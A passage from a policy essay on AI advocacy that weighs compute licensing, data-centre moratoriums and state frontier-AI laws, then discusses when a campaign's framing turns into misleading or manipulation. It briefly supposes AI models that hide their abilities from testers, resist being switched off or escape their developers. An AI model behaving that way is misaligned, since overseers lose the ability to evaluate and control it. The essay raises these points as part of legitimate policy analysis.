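Institutions tend to keep the structure they were given to handle their first problem. In 1946, after the first atomic bombs, Congress created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and gave it exclusive jurisdiction over civilian and military nuclear matters. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* notes that people have called it one of the most powerful congressional committees in history. The committee lasted until 1977, and for most of that time the Atomic Energy Commission, which it oversaw, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress separated those jobs in 1974, by which time the public had turned against the technology. CAISI, which tests American models and also helps them compete, could have the same conflict of interest.

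Secret institutions can open up, but it may take decades. The Department of Energy inherited the country's nuclear weapons plants and for years largely kept outside environmental regulators away from them. In 1989 the FBI raided the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado over suspected environmental crimes. The department then had to clean up its sites while state and federal regulators supervised. New institutions gained a role because people had come to see the plants as polluters and not just as part of the nation's defense, much as Baumgartner and Jones would predict.

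A security body can also become far more useful to the public. The US Centers for Disease Control began as a wartime programme to keep malaria away from military bases. In 1951, during the Korean War, its chief epidemiologist, Alexander Langmuir, used fear of biological attack to win support for a corps of disease investigators. They spent most of their time on natural outbreaks, and in 1955 they helped trace a cluster of polio cases to faulty vaccine. They could do this because tracing an outbreak takes much the same skills whether an enemy or a manufacturer caused it.

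American drug regulation widened in response to disasters. Under a 1906 law, officials mainly policed contaminated and mislabelled products. Congress required evidence of safety before sale only in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 people. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, it also required evidence that drugs worked. Waiting for disasters to prompt wider regulation is a bad plan for AI, which might cause one from which nobody recovers.

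The American measures of 2026 differ in how easily they could be extended to other dangers. If a president rewrote the order, the NSA's testers could learn to check whether a model hides its abilities or resists being switched off, and the agency's access to the models and its technical staff would still be useful. A licence that depends on the user's nationality would be much harder to extend, because an AI agent that escapes its developers has no nationality.

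A president can also revoke an order as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's. The safety institute that Biden's officials set up survived the revocation, with a new name and some awkward new duties, perhaps because it already had staff, agreements with companies and supporters in both parties. An advocate who wants a lasting policy may therefore do better to secure a small testing body with a narrow remit than a sweeping order with nobody to carry it out.

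## When does the policy not fit the harm it is sold on?

People who support a law because of one harm can reasonably expect it to reduce that harm. Their opponents will check whether it does, and judges may too. Three questions show how well a policy fits the reason its supporters give for it:

1. Would the policy reduce the advertised harm?
2. Would a narrower policy do as well?
3. Does the burden fall on those who cause the harm?

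Courts in Europe and the United States ask similar questions when a government restricts a basic right. The answers depend on what the policy does, regardless of whether its supporters are sincere.

### Licensing large models to protect children

Suppose Test It First, the imaginary group with the leaflet for parents, asks the government to license every model that took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train, and tells parents that this will protect children from chatbots. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold to define a frontier model.

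A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations needed to train a model as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) it is trained on. Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which anyone can download and turn into a companion chatbot, come in three sizes, each trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The smallest has 8 billion parameters, so training it took about 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations.

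| Model | Parameters | Training operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 0.7% |
| Medium Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6% |
| Large Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 36% |

A companion chatbot built on any of these models would need no licence. The smallest model would need about 140 times as much training text to reach the threshold, and a chatbot can be charming and remember a teenager's name without being that capable. OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, but the research group Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4, GPT-4o's predecessor, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

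The leading assistants of late 2026 are probably above the threshold, and many teenagers use them, so the licence would protect some children. Suppose 40 of every 100 harmful conversations involve licensed models, and testing prevents half the harm wherever it applies. The licence would then prevent 20 of the 100. Requiring the same tests for every chatbot open to children, whatever its size, would prevent 50. Unlike the licence, this rule would cover a reckless companion app below the threshold and exempt a frontier model that only chemists use.

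This makes child safety a poor reason for the licence, but the licence could still be a good policy against catastrophe, because training compute is a rough guide to how capable a model is.

The opposite mistake is to credit an age check with reducing catastrophic risk. Suppose minors make up 5% of the people who would try to build a weapon with a chatbot's help, and an age check stops half of them. Attempts would fall by 2.5%, and the risk of losing control of AI would not change. Checking the identity of customers who want help with dangerous biology would reduce catastrophic risk more, and adults could still ask ordinary questions without showing identification.

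### Water, bills and noise

The fit between harm and policy matters most at the moment for data centres, because their opponents keep winning. On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict them, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). Across the measures, 77% of voters sided against data centres, and citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that in Texas the winning candidate for senator had campaigned against a tax break for data centres, and the winning candidate for governor had campaigned for a moratorium.

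New York had already acted in July, when Governor Kathy Hochul blocked new data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year, the first statewide moratorium in the country. The official reasons include grid reliability, electricity bills and fresh water (Thompson Hine, *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers*). Hochul also cited noise at the signing (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). The state had hardly any large data centres to begin with (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*). In early December a stricter bill was on its way to Hochul (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*).

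The complaint about water is the weakest of the three, though it is also the most common. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, where almost two-thirds of the speakers raised it, and notes that data centres use little water compared with factories or farms. In *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), Andy Masley, a former physics teacher who writes about AI and the environment, estimates that someone would have to send a chatbot 200 to 1,000 prompts to raise their daily water use or emissions by 1%. He adds that the researcher behind a famous claim that each prompt uses a bottle of water now thinks current models use about 30 times less. But low average use doesn't rule out local problems. Google's original plan in Uruguay, for example, would have used a great deal of drinking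 water in one place.

The complaint about bills is better founded, because utilities sometimes charge all their customers for the upgrades a data centre needs. In New York, 28 large projects waiting to connect would add 9,682 megawatts to the state's demand, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. Noise and air pollution are also real problems, as *Andy Masley on the data center backlash* (2026) acknowledges.

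A moratorium does fairly well on the test as protection against these harms. It prevents them for as long as it lasts, and it burdens the companies that would cause them. A narrower policy would let companies build if they paid for their own grid connections, met noise limits and stayed within the local water supply. A temporary halt while officials write those rules is therefore easier to defend than a permanent ban. The industry's main objection is that a town also gives up jobs and tax revenue. Its trade group made this argument to Governing after voters approved a ban in June.

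### Would it slow AI?

Some people support the moratoriums to slow AI down, but a local ban is much less effective for that purpose because companies can build elsewhere. After a developer withdrew from Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar project about a hundred miles away. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* reports that at least 100 localities have their own moratoriums, but predicts no effect on the national build-out.

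Masley is worried about AI risk but doesn't think this is a reason to go along with false claims about water, partly because the backlash probably won't make AI safer. Masley cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist, that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by 5 to 10 hours, even if none of the blocked projects moved elsewhere. The estimate is plausible for New York but less so for Texas or Virginia, where companies are building far more.

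Masley also thinks the bans target the wrong data centres. Companies train frontier models at perhaps a dozen sites, often far from angry neighbours, and Masley knows of no ban that has stopped one of these sites. Blocking other data centres mostly makes AI slower and more expensive for the public, who then see less of what it can do while the models keep improving. Masley may be understating how much the bans affect training, because sales help to pay for it. But a rule that starts at 50 megawatts gives companies a reason to build many sites just below that size, and Masley points out that these are harder for a government to monitor than a few very large ones.

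Campaigning for a moratorium could also backfire politically. Voters may come to see a moratorium as the toughest position on AI, and a politician who has delivered one may feel no need to regulate the models. Someone who believes that AI is a wasteful toy also has little reason to fear that it will become powerful.

Masley's other reason is that people who worry about catastrophe need the public's trust. They already ask the public to believe something extraordinary, so they must be careful with simple facts. Masley thinks a movement built on bad statistics would attract people who don't check them, and that tricking people into an alliance treats them with contempt. As far as Masley knows, no AI safety group has spread the false claims about water.

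Masley says a national moratorium with strict export controls could prove this view of the backlash wrong. Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez have proposed roughly that. The U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres anywhere in the country until Congress passes laws that require government approval of AI products before release, protect workers, and prevent data centres from raising people's bills or harming the environment. It would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

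The bill's sponsors are open about their aims. Its findings include Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, and Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that the bill would slow AI development. News coverage doesn't always convey those aims. The Associated Press opened its story, carried by PBS as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), with workers, consumers and the environment, and called the bill unlikely to advance. The bill would also cover some large liquid-cooled facilities that have nothing to do with frontier models.

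### What the backlash is good for

A town can refuse a data centre over noise without having a view on AI risk, and its refusal can have real effects. Understanding AI cites an analysis by the news site Heatmap that found local opposition preceded the cancellation of more than 25 projects in 2025, and that about 40% of projects that met such opposition were cancelled. In *NIMBYism as an AI governance tool*, an online discussion among people interested in AI risk, one sceptic replied that AI companies would pay more, as a billionaire would for a house. Paying more works when land is scarce, but if a town bans data centres, the company has to move or negotiate.

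In a negotiation, residents can ask for lower bills, quieter equipment or a share of the revenue. Brookings sees this as the main use of a moratorium, because it gives communities time to work out what they want. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* argues for a national pause partly because developers respond to local ones by moving to districts with weaker protections. After opposition in Memphis, one project moved just across the state line, where it affected the same air and water. Mahoney connects the votes to a much older demand by Black environmental campaigners for a say in what companies build near their homes.

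Masley doubts that residents would use this leverage to make frontier models safer, because few people who oppose data centres give anything like catastrophic risk as their reason when pollsters let them answer in their own words. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) takes the opposite view, that data centres have become a stand-in for wider anger about AI, based on a poll by Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises AI companies. Only a small fraction of opponents lived near a data centre, and more respondents supported a moratorium (49%) than would oppose a data centre near their own home (34%). But people can worry about their electricity bills without living near a data centre, and a reader of Masley's blog pointed out that companies plan many more data centres than they have built. If bills are the main concern, a company can end the dispute by paying for its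 own power, without addressing the safety of its models.

Staying out of the fight may also hurt advocates. One participant in the forum discussion *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety* argued that people are confused when someone who says AI might kill everyone also opposes a moratorium. Another replied that there are many policies between a moratorium and cheering on the companies. An advocate could support a town's right to refuse a data centre, correct the figures about water use, and say that neither will make frontier models safe.

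### Laws that name the catastrophe

Three American bills had almost no mismatch between the policy and the harm it was sold on, because their sponsors said the bills were about catastrophic risk. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, and New York's passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. SB 53 followed in California in 2025, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

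| Bill | Main duties on frontier developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Safety plans, outside audits, the ability to shut a model down, no release if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Published safety plans, reports on new models, summaries of risk assessments, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as passed | Safety plans, incident reports, no release if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | Rewritten before it took effect |
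| RAISE Act, as amended | Mostly the same as SB 53, with faster incident reports and a stronger regulator | In force from January 2027 |

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so that objection can't have been decisive. SB 53 requires much less of companies than SB 1047 would have. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) describes duties to publish and report, and the law gives the state no power to stop a release.

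The sponsors made further concessions, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. They exempted companies with revenue below $500 million from the heavier duties and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. In the final law, for example, the category for loss of control of a model covers only incidents that cause death or injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face would not have qualified under it.

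MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says that New York Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless legislators replaced its text with California's. Legislators lost the ban on releasing dangerous models and most of the original fines, but kept some additions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's financial regulator gained broad power to write and enforce rules. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) notes that Hochul signed the bill eight days after President Trump's order against state AI laws.

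So, at least in two Democratic states, advocates who accept transparency instead of control can get a law on catastrophic risk without presenting it as something else. It is unclear whether another frame would have kept the stronger duties. California's chatbot bill, AB 1064, was about children, but it lost its safety audits and was then vetoed too.

### Scanning messages to protect children

In the dispute over encrypted messages, a popular purpose supported a very broad policy. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to look for child sexual abuse material, even in encrypted chats. A service could comply by scanning each image on the user's phone before encrypting it.

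Child abuse is a terrible harm, and supporters of scanning messages for images of it had a serious argument, because companies can't report what is in messages they can't see. Scanning would catch some offenders, although others would switch to different software. The larger problem is that it would burden innocent people. Suppose people send a billion images, of which 1,000 are new abuse images. A scanner that detected 90% of these and wrongly flagged one innocent image in 1,000 would produce 900 correct alarms and about a million false ones. Matching known images makes far fewer mistakes but still means inspecting everybody's messages. A narrower policy would let police search particular suspects' devices with a judge's permission.

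Security researchers warned that governments could use the same software to look for anything else. In 2023 journalists at Balkan Insight published the minutes of a meeting at which officials from Europol, the EU's police agency, had suggested extending detection to other crimes. The proposal covered only child abuse, but its supporters couldn't promise that later governments would keep that limit.

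Apple announced a plan in 2021 to scan photos for abuse material before upload, and abandoned it the next year after similar objections. Britain's Online Safety Act included a power to require scanning, but ministers said in 2023 that Ofcom would use it only once suitable technology existed. In November 2025, after more than three years of argument, EU governments agreed on a version without compulsory scanning. Concern for children kept these proposals under discussion for years, but it didn't overcome the objection that the scanning would apply to nearly everyone.

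Advocates of AI regulation could easily face the same objection. A duty to monitor everything users ask a chatbot might help catch someone designing a pathogen. If a government introduced it to protect teenagers, adults would want to know why it applied to them.

### When does a poor fit do damage?

A policy can serve several purposes without harm if its supporters state them all. London's congestion charge reduces traffic and raises money for public transport, and its supporters can openly give both reasons. Similarly, a voter who cares only about electricity costs can see that the sponsors of the Sanders bill also want to slow AI, and can decide whether to support it anyway. When all the purposes are stated, each part of a policy needs to fit only one of them.

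Problems start when the advertised purpose is the only public reason for the policy. If people supported a data-centre ban because of water use, a company can address their concern by changing its cooling system, as Google did in Uruguay. They may then vote for repeal, and from their point of view they would be right. Advocates who were counting on the ban to slow AI would have no public argument left for keeping it.

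Courts can do the same thing faster. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a Californian law against selling violent video games to children, partly because the law didn't cover other violent media, which made the justices doubt its stated purpose. A child-safety licence that missed most companion chatbots would raise the same doubt if a judge thought the licence restricted speech. Judges are much more lenient about ordinary business regulation and accept almost any plausible purpose for it. They can be stricter with officials. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the administration's stated reason for it appeared contrived.

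A law can also survive and do little about catastrophic risk. A regulator that licenses frontier models in the name of child safety will probably test mainly how they talk to teenagers. A company could pass every test with a model that hides its abilities from its developers, and then advertise that the government had found the model safe.

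## When does choosing a frame become deception?

A campaign can deceive its supporters even when its policy would do what it promises. Suppose the independent tests that Test It First wants would make chatbots much safer for teenagers. If the founders mainly fear that humans will lose control of AI and hide this from the parents who sign their petition, the benefit to teenagers doesn't make the petition honest. But the founders can't tell every parent everything they believe, so there has to be a line between leaving things out and deceiving people.

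Choosing what to emphasise becomes a problem when it leaves listeners with a false belief that matters to their decision. Every speaker has to leave something out. A volunteer on a doorstep might have 30 seconds, or about 75 words, and if they use them all on extinction, they can't mention jobs or children. A doctor who recommends a flu jab may mention only that it will protect the patient, although the clinic also wants to protect everyone the patient meets. Few patients would feel deceived if they found out, because the second reason wouldn't have changed their decision.

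### True statements that mislead

In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (2021), the philosopher Jennifer Saul defines a lie as something false that a person knowingly says in order to deceive. A person deliberately misleads by saying something true in order to give the audience a false belief. Saul's example of a lie is "I'm an expert on statistics". Someone could give the same false impression without lying by truthfully saying "I've appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission Panel".

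Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that misleading is no better than lying if everything else is equal, though many people think it is the lesser wrong. The philosopher Clea Rees argues in *Better lie* that misleading is usually worse, because it exploits more of the listener's trust. To be misled, the listener has to believe the words, as with a lie, and also work out in good faith what they imply.

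Webber (2015), in *Honesty Distinguishes Lying From Misleading*, defends the ordinary view that lying is worse than misleading. If someone asks whether you know who broke a window, you might hide that you do by answering, "I was not there at the time." A suspicious listener can still ask, "But do you know who did it?" If you are willing to mislead but not to lie, you will answer the second question truthfully. Webber argues that lying does more damage because it makes everything you say unreliable. Berstler, in *What's the Good of Language?*, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that lying is unfair, because liars break a convention of truthfulness that misleaders still keep.

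Webber's follow-up question helps only people who suspect something, and most parents at a school meeting have no reason to. Webber accepts this and argues only that honest people need a general attitude that lying is worse than misleading, even if it isn't worse in every case. None of these philosophers treats misleading as harmless, so a campaigner can't defend a leaflet just by saying that every sentence in it is true.

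*Is lying morally different from misleading?* presented 761 people with ten matched cases, and they mostly judged other people's lying and misleading to be equally wrong, which seems to fit Saul's view. But when asked how they would deceive someone if they had to, a clear majority preferred to mislead, which seems closer to Webber's. This preference may be why campaigners who would never lie to a parent can feel comfortable misleading one.

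### When is a hidden motive manipulative?

A speaker can withhold a motive without misleading anyone. A woman might campaign for safer chatbots because her brother died by suicide, and she doesn't owe strangers that story. A group's aim is different because it affects what the group will do with the support it wins. Parents have a much stronger claim to know that Test It First wants to regulate frontier models than to know what happened in a volunteer's family.

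In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), the political theorist Robert Goodin defined manipulation as exercising power deceptively and against other people's "putative will". Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, explains that someone's putative will is what they would have chosen without the interference. On this definition, if the founders hide their larger fear from a mother who signs the petition, they have deceived her, but they have manipulated her only if she would otherwise have refused.

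According to City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, Goodin's catalogue of methods includes secrecy, which withholds true and relevant facts, and propaganda, which spreads accurate but incomplete reports. A reframed campaign could use both without saying anything false. It could also manipulate people while being open about its aims. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists exaggeration as a common tactic, and a campaigner who claims that chatbots have harmed twice as many children as they have is exaggerating even if she also mentions extinction.

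Noggle doubts that manipulation always involves deception, since a child who nags for ice cream hides nothing. The same example counts against Radim Bělohrad's theory that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones, though his theory describes pretexts very well. Cohen (2025), in *On Manipulation in Politics*, argues that some political manipulation isn't wrong. Whether we call a frame manipulative therefore matters less than what people lose, such as the chance for parents who sign under a pretext to decide what their names will support.

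### One policy, several reasons

The main defence of reframing is that people can support the same policy for different reasons. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. His *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) gives the example of protecting endangered species. One person believes we have obligations to nature, another wants stable ecosystems, and a third hopes that some obscure species will provide a medicine. Sunstein argues that judges reach such agreements all the time, because they have many cases to decide and could not settle their deepest disagreements first. They also let people show respect, since nobody has to attack anyone else's basic commitments.

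The philosopher John Rawls had a related idea, the overlapping consensus. As Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) explains, Catholics and secular humanists might accept the same basic principles of justice, each for their own reasons. Sunstein is more interested in people who can't agree on principles but can agree on a particular case. That is closer to the situation with AI, where a worried parent and someone who expects extinction may never agree on how dangerous AI is, but could both support a bill on testing.

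Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They thought people worried about AI's present effects and people worried about its long-term effects could work together on military AI, disinformation and the publication of risky research. If the two camps fought in public, policymakers might treat them as rival interest groups and listen to neither.

They also describe how such agreements can fail. Allies who never discuss their differences don't know where their agreement ends, so it can collapse suddenly. The coalition that defeated the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws had this weakness, because a later offer to trade those laws for child-safety rules gave its members different interests. A quick agreement can also cut short a conversation that would have led to a better policy. And allies may agree only on something too vague to commit them to anything,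 such as "responsible AI development".

Stix and Maas count the Universal Declaration of Human Rights among the successes of this approach. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights on condition that nobody asked them why. That condition was harmless because they all knew they disagreed and chose to leave the matter alone, whereas parents who sign under a pretext don't know there is a disagreement. Sunstein's argument is a good defence of allies who set their reasons aside, but it doesn't justify concealing an aim from an ally.

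### Does it matter why people help?

*The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (Baum, 2015) goes further and argues that people's motives often needn't matter. Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, agrees that we should prevent catastrophes for the sake of the far future, but says many people care little about it. In one study, people discounted lives saved in 20 years at 25% a year, which makes one life saved today count as much as about 87 saved 20 years from now (1.25^20 ≈ 87).

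Baum therefore recommends looking for actions that people already want for other reasons. Better public health systems help against ordinary flu as well as a pandemic that could end civilisation. Efficient buildings save money and reduce emissions. People may want general rules for new technologies because of some other technology, and those rules could provide a framework for regulating dangerous AI. "The far future does not care why people acted to help it," Baum writes, adding that it can be disrespectful to expect people to drop everything they care about for its sake.

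Baum expects that people will rarely mind if their actions also help the far future. That is surely right about hospital patients, who want better care and get it, whatever the planners were thinking. People who sign a petition have more reason to mind, because they lend their names to a group that will later negotiate, and its real priorities will affect what it gives up.

The approach also stops working when a policy requires a big sacrifice. Baum says that the benefits to the far future may be the only justification for giving up a technology altogether. A testing bill can win support from people who back it for other reasons, but a campaign to halt AI development will probably have to persuade people that the catastrophic risk is real.

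### Arguing from reasons you don't hold

Advocates who take up Baum's approach will sometimes offer reasons that don't move them. Philosophers disagree about whether this is acceptable in debates over public reason, the reasons citizens owe one another for laws that bind them all. Jonathan Quong and Micah Schwartzman argue that people should be sincere and offer only justifications they find sound. Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier think a law can be justified if each citizen has some good reason to accept it, even if no two citizens have the same one. Their view leaves more room for arguments that persuade only the listener.

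Rawls took a middle position in a 1997 essay, allowing people to argue from premises they don't accept but think their listeners do, as long as they openly explain what they are doing. An atheist could tell a churchgoer, "I don't share your faith, but I think it gives you a reason to support this law." Similarly, someone who fears AI could tell a town, "Noise isn't what worries me about data centres, but it worries you, and this ban would prevent it."

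Noggle describes a stricter standard from Keith Dowding, under which speakers should offer only the reasons that persuaded them and stir up only emotions they feel themselves, on the same grounds. A politician who fears that immigrants will vote for the other party shouldn't try to make voters fear immigrant crime. Likewise, an advocate who isn't afraid of chatbots shouldn't try to frighten parents with them. Dowding offers this standard as a way to be sure of avoiding manipulation, so a speaker who fails it hasn't necessarily manipulated anyone. Rawls's atheist, for example, fails it without deceiving anyone.

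Many advocates sincerely fear both kinds of harm, and even they can find it hard to tell how much each fear motivates them. It may help to imagine that someone proved people could always switch AI off. If a founder of Test It First would still campaign for the bill, child safety is one of her own reasons. If she would lose interest, she is using child safety only to persuade other people.

### The case for saying it outright

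Two months before ControlAI began its deepfake campaign, Leahy and Alfour criticized strategic silence in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They had met many people in AI safety who privately thought AGI development should stop, but who publicly supported milder measures because they expected to lose credibility if they said so. Leahy and Alfour objected most to people endorsing responsible scaling policies, in which companies set out the safeguards they will need before they build more capable models. They wrote that people who hide their beliefs in ways that predictably mislead others are lying, whatever their intentions. Saul would call most of this misleading rather than lying, but would think it no less wrong.

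Leahy and Alfour also argue that silence makes it harder for everyone else to speak. When they called for a halt, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed. Suppose 40 of 50 experts want a halt but only five say so publicly. A politician who counts public statements will think 10% of experts want a halt, when 80% do, and will take the five for extremists.

Readers found several problems with the essay. One pointed out that people who don't mention their weekly iron supplement leave others with a false belief, but nobody would call them liars. Another noted that campaigners can honestly call for fewer nuclear weapons without adding that world peace would be better still. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom the essay accused of the "loudest silence", denied hiding anything. These replies show that the essay's definition of lying is too broad, but they are a weak defense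 of someone who advises a government on AI and doesn't mention that they think AI might kill everyone.

A third reader discussed advocates who talk about AI-designed bioweapons but worry more about an AI takeover. The reader didn't think these advocates were lying, because they sincerely fear bioweapons too, but said they would be if they played down a takeover when asked about it point-blank. Someone then cited a March 2023 Senate hearing at which Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Matheny said he didn't know, called the question very difficult, and listed policies that would help either way. One reader thought this misrepresented his beliefs, and another thought it a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie. Outsiders can't settle that, because an expert who honestly doesn't know and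 one who is being evasive could give the same answer. Even a direct question, then, may not reveal what someone believes.

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) asks advocates to say plainly what they think the real problem is. Someone who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger does not do this if they say only that terrorists might use AI to make bioweapons. Soares suspects that hedging makes people suspicious, and gives SB 1047 as an example. In Soares's account, the bill mainly asked for annual reports, which seemed inconsistent with its supporters believing that AI could kill everyone, so politicians took it for an attempt to burden a normal industry. That account understates the bill, whose duties went well beyond reporting. A friend of Soares who had helped draft it thought it should have been milder, and Soares admits that the veto fits both views.

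Soares has better evidence that officials can handle hearing about extinction. He and Yudkowsky asked roughly seven national security professionals to comment on their book, and five praised it strongly. Most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised it in private. These responses are encouraging for advocates of candour, but the sample of professionals is tiny, and a book has much more room to make the case than a leaflet.

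In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online material, Soares and Yudkowsky add that when advocates defend a concern they consider secondary, their arguments sound slightly off because they know why it is secondary. The two also don't expect the world to stumble into an adequate response to superintelligence while it is thinking about deepfakes. They concede that the issues overlap and that advocates can use the overlap to win support. Soares is happy to tell a senator who doesn't share the fear, "we can work together in areas where our interests overlap". So they accept advocates raising both dangers, but object to replacing the larger one with a smaller one.

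The same disagreement has come up in online discussions. One participant saw nothing to gain from "hiding under the banner" of moderate harms, since governments might then pass laws that dealt only with those harms. Another replied that present harms and catastrophe are closely related, and that working with people who care about copyright, for instance, is a partnership rather than a disguise. In a separate discussion, someone said a broad coalition would make more sense if a feasible policy that would greatly reduce the risk already existed. This person thought the necessary measures were so drastic that nobody would accept them without understanding the danger. That is close to Baum's point about sacrifice, although the two started from opposite sides.

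### Held together by a vague word

Coalition members can also mislead one another without hiding anything if they use the same word for different things. Andrew Critch, the deepfake letter's lead author, calls such a coalition a "conflationary alliance" in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*. Over about ten years, Critch asked roughly 30 people what they meant by "consciousness" and remembers 17 different answers, including being awake, feeling pleasure and pain, and having a sense of purpose. More than 80% of the time, people seemed surprised to hear what others had said.

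The interviews were informal and Critch reported them from memory, so the numbers are rough, but the explanation is plausible. More people will agree that "conscious beings deserve protection" if each can interpret "conscious" in their preferred way. Defining the word could then split the alliance, so its members tend to resist attempts to do so.

In *Conflationary Alliances*, Critch suggests that "safety" may be another such word. Imagine 100 people marching behind a banner that reads "Make AI safe". Fifty are thinking of children, 30 of hackers and 20 of losing control of AI. If the government passes an age-check law and calls it an AI safety act, the first group may be satisfied, while the other two may wonder why the law doesn't address their concerns. If the organisers didn't realise that people meant different things, they made a mistake, but if they knew and let each group think that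 everyone agreed with it, they misled all the marchers.

Critch's rule is to build such alliances only when he is willing to acknowledge the different meanings. The deepfake letter's brief note about signers' other reasons partly met this rule. More practically, Stix and Maas propose that allies agree on something concrete, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. Marchers can then check whether the tests cover their concerns, whatever they mean by "safe".

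### Four criteria and their exceptions

These arguments suggest four criteria for an honest campaign:

1. The speaker believes that the stated harm matters.
2. The policy would reduce that harm.
3. The speaker would disclose any further aim if asked.
4. Supporters would still back the policy if they knew about that aim.

The first follows from Dowding's standard. The second follows from the philosopher Claudia Mills's account of manipulation, which Noggle also discusses. She describes manipulation as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. For example, protecting children is a bad reason to support a law that wouldn't protect them. The third and fourth roughly match Goodin's two conditions, deception and interference with what people would otherwise have chosen.

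Each criterion has exceptions. The advocate who tells a town that she doesn't mind the noise from data centres fails the first criterion, but she is being open. Whether a speaker believes in the stated harm matters only if she claims or implies that she does.

Honest people can fail the second test by being wrong. American programmes such as Scared Straight took teenagers into prisons to frighten them away from crime, and later trials found that the visits made offending more likely. The programmes' supporters misjudged the policy, but that doesn't mean they deceived anyone. It would be fairer to ask whether speakers have good grounds for thinking a policy will work, and whether they admit their doubts.

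A deceptive campaign can pass the third test. The founders of Test It First might be willing to answer any question truthfully, but that would be little help to 200 parents who signed without asking one because it never occurred to them that a child-safety group was worried about human extinction.

A campaign can fail the fourth test even when it is open about its aims. The Sanders bill on data centres, for example, mentions extinction in its findings. A man who supports it because of his electricity costs might change his mind if he read them, but the sponsors haven't hidden anything from him. A dishonest campaign can also pass the test. If a speaker falsely tells parents that she has no other aim, she has lied even to those who would have signed anyway.

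The last two criteria are more useful together. If a further aim would change hardly anyone's mind, being ready to answer questions about it is probably enough. If it would change many people's minds, the speaker should mention it before asking for signatures. Test It First could measure this by telling half of a random sample of parents about its larger fear. If 60% signed without hearing about the fear and 58% signed after hearing about it, leaving it out would gain the group few signatures. If only 35% signed after hearing about it, much of the group's support would depend on parents not knowing.

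### One campaigner, four statements

Suppose Rosa speaks for Test It First at a school. She believes chatbots harm children, but she is more afraid of losing control of AI, and the bill would reduce both risks. A quarter of the parents in the room would refuse to sign if they knew about her larger fear. The table shows grades for four things she might say.

| What Rosa says | What she is doing | Grade |
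|---|---|---|
| "Chatbots have hurt children, and this bill would help. I'm even more afraid that we'll lose control of AI, and it requires tests for that too." | Using an open entry point | Honest |
| "Chatbots have hurt children, and this bill would make companies test for that." | Withholding an aim | Fine as an opening, but not enough before people sign |
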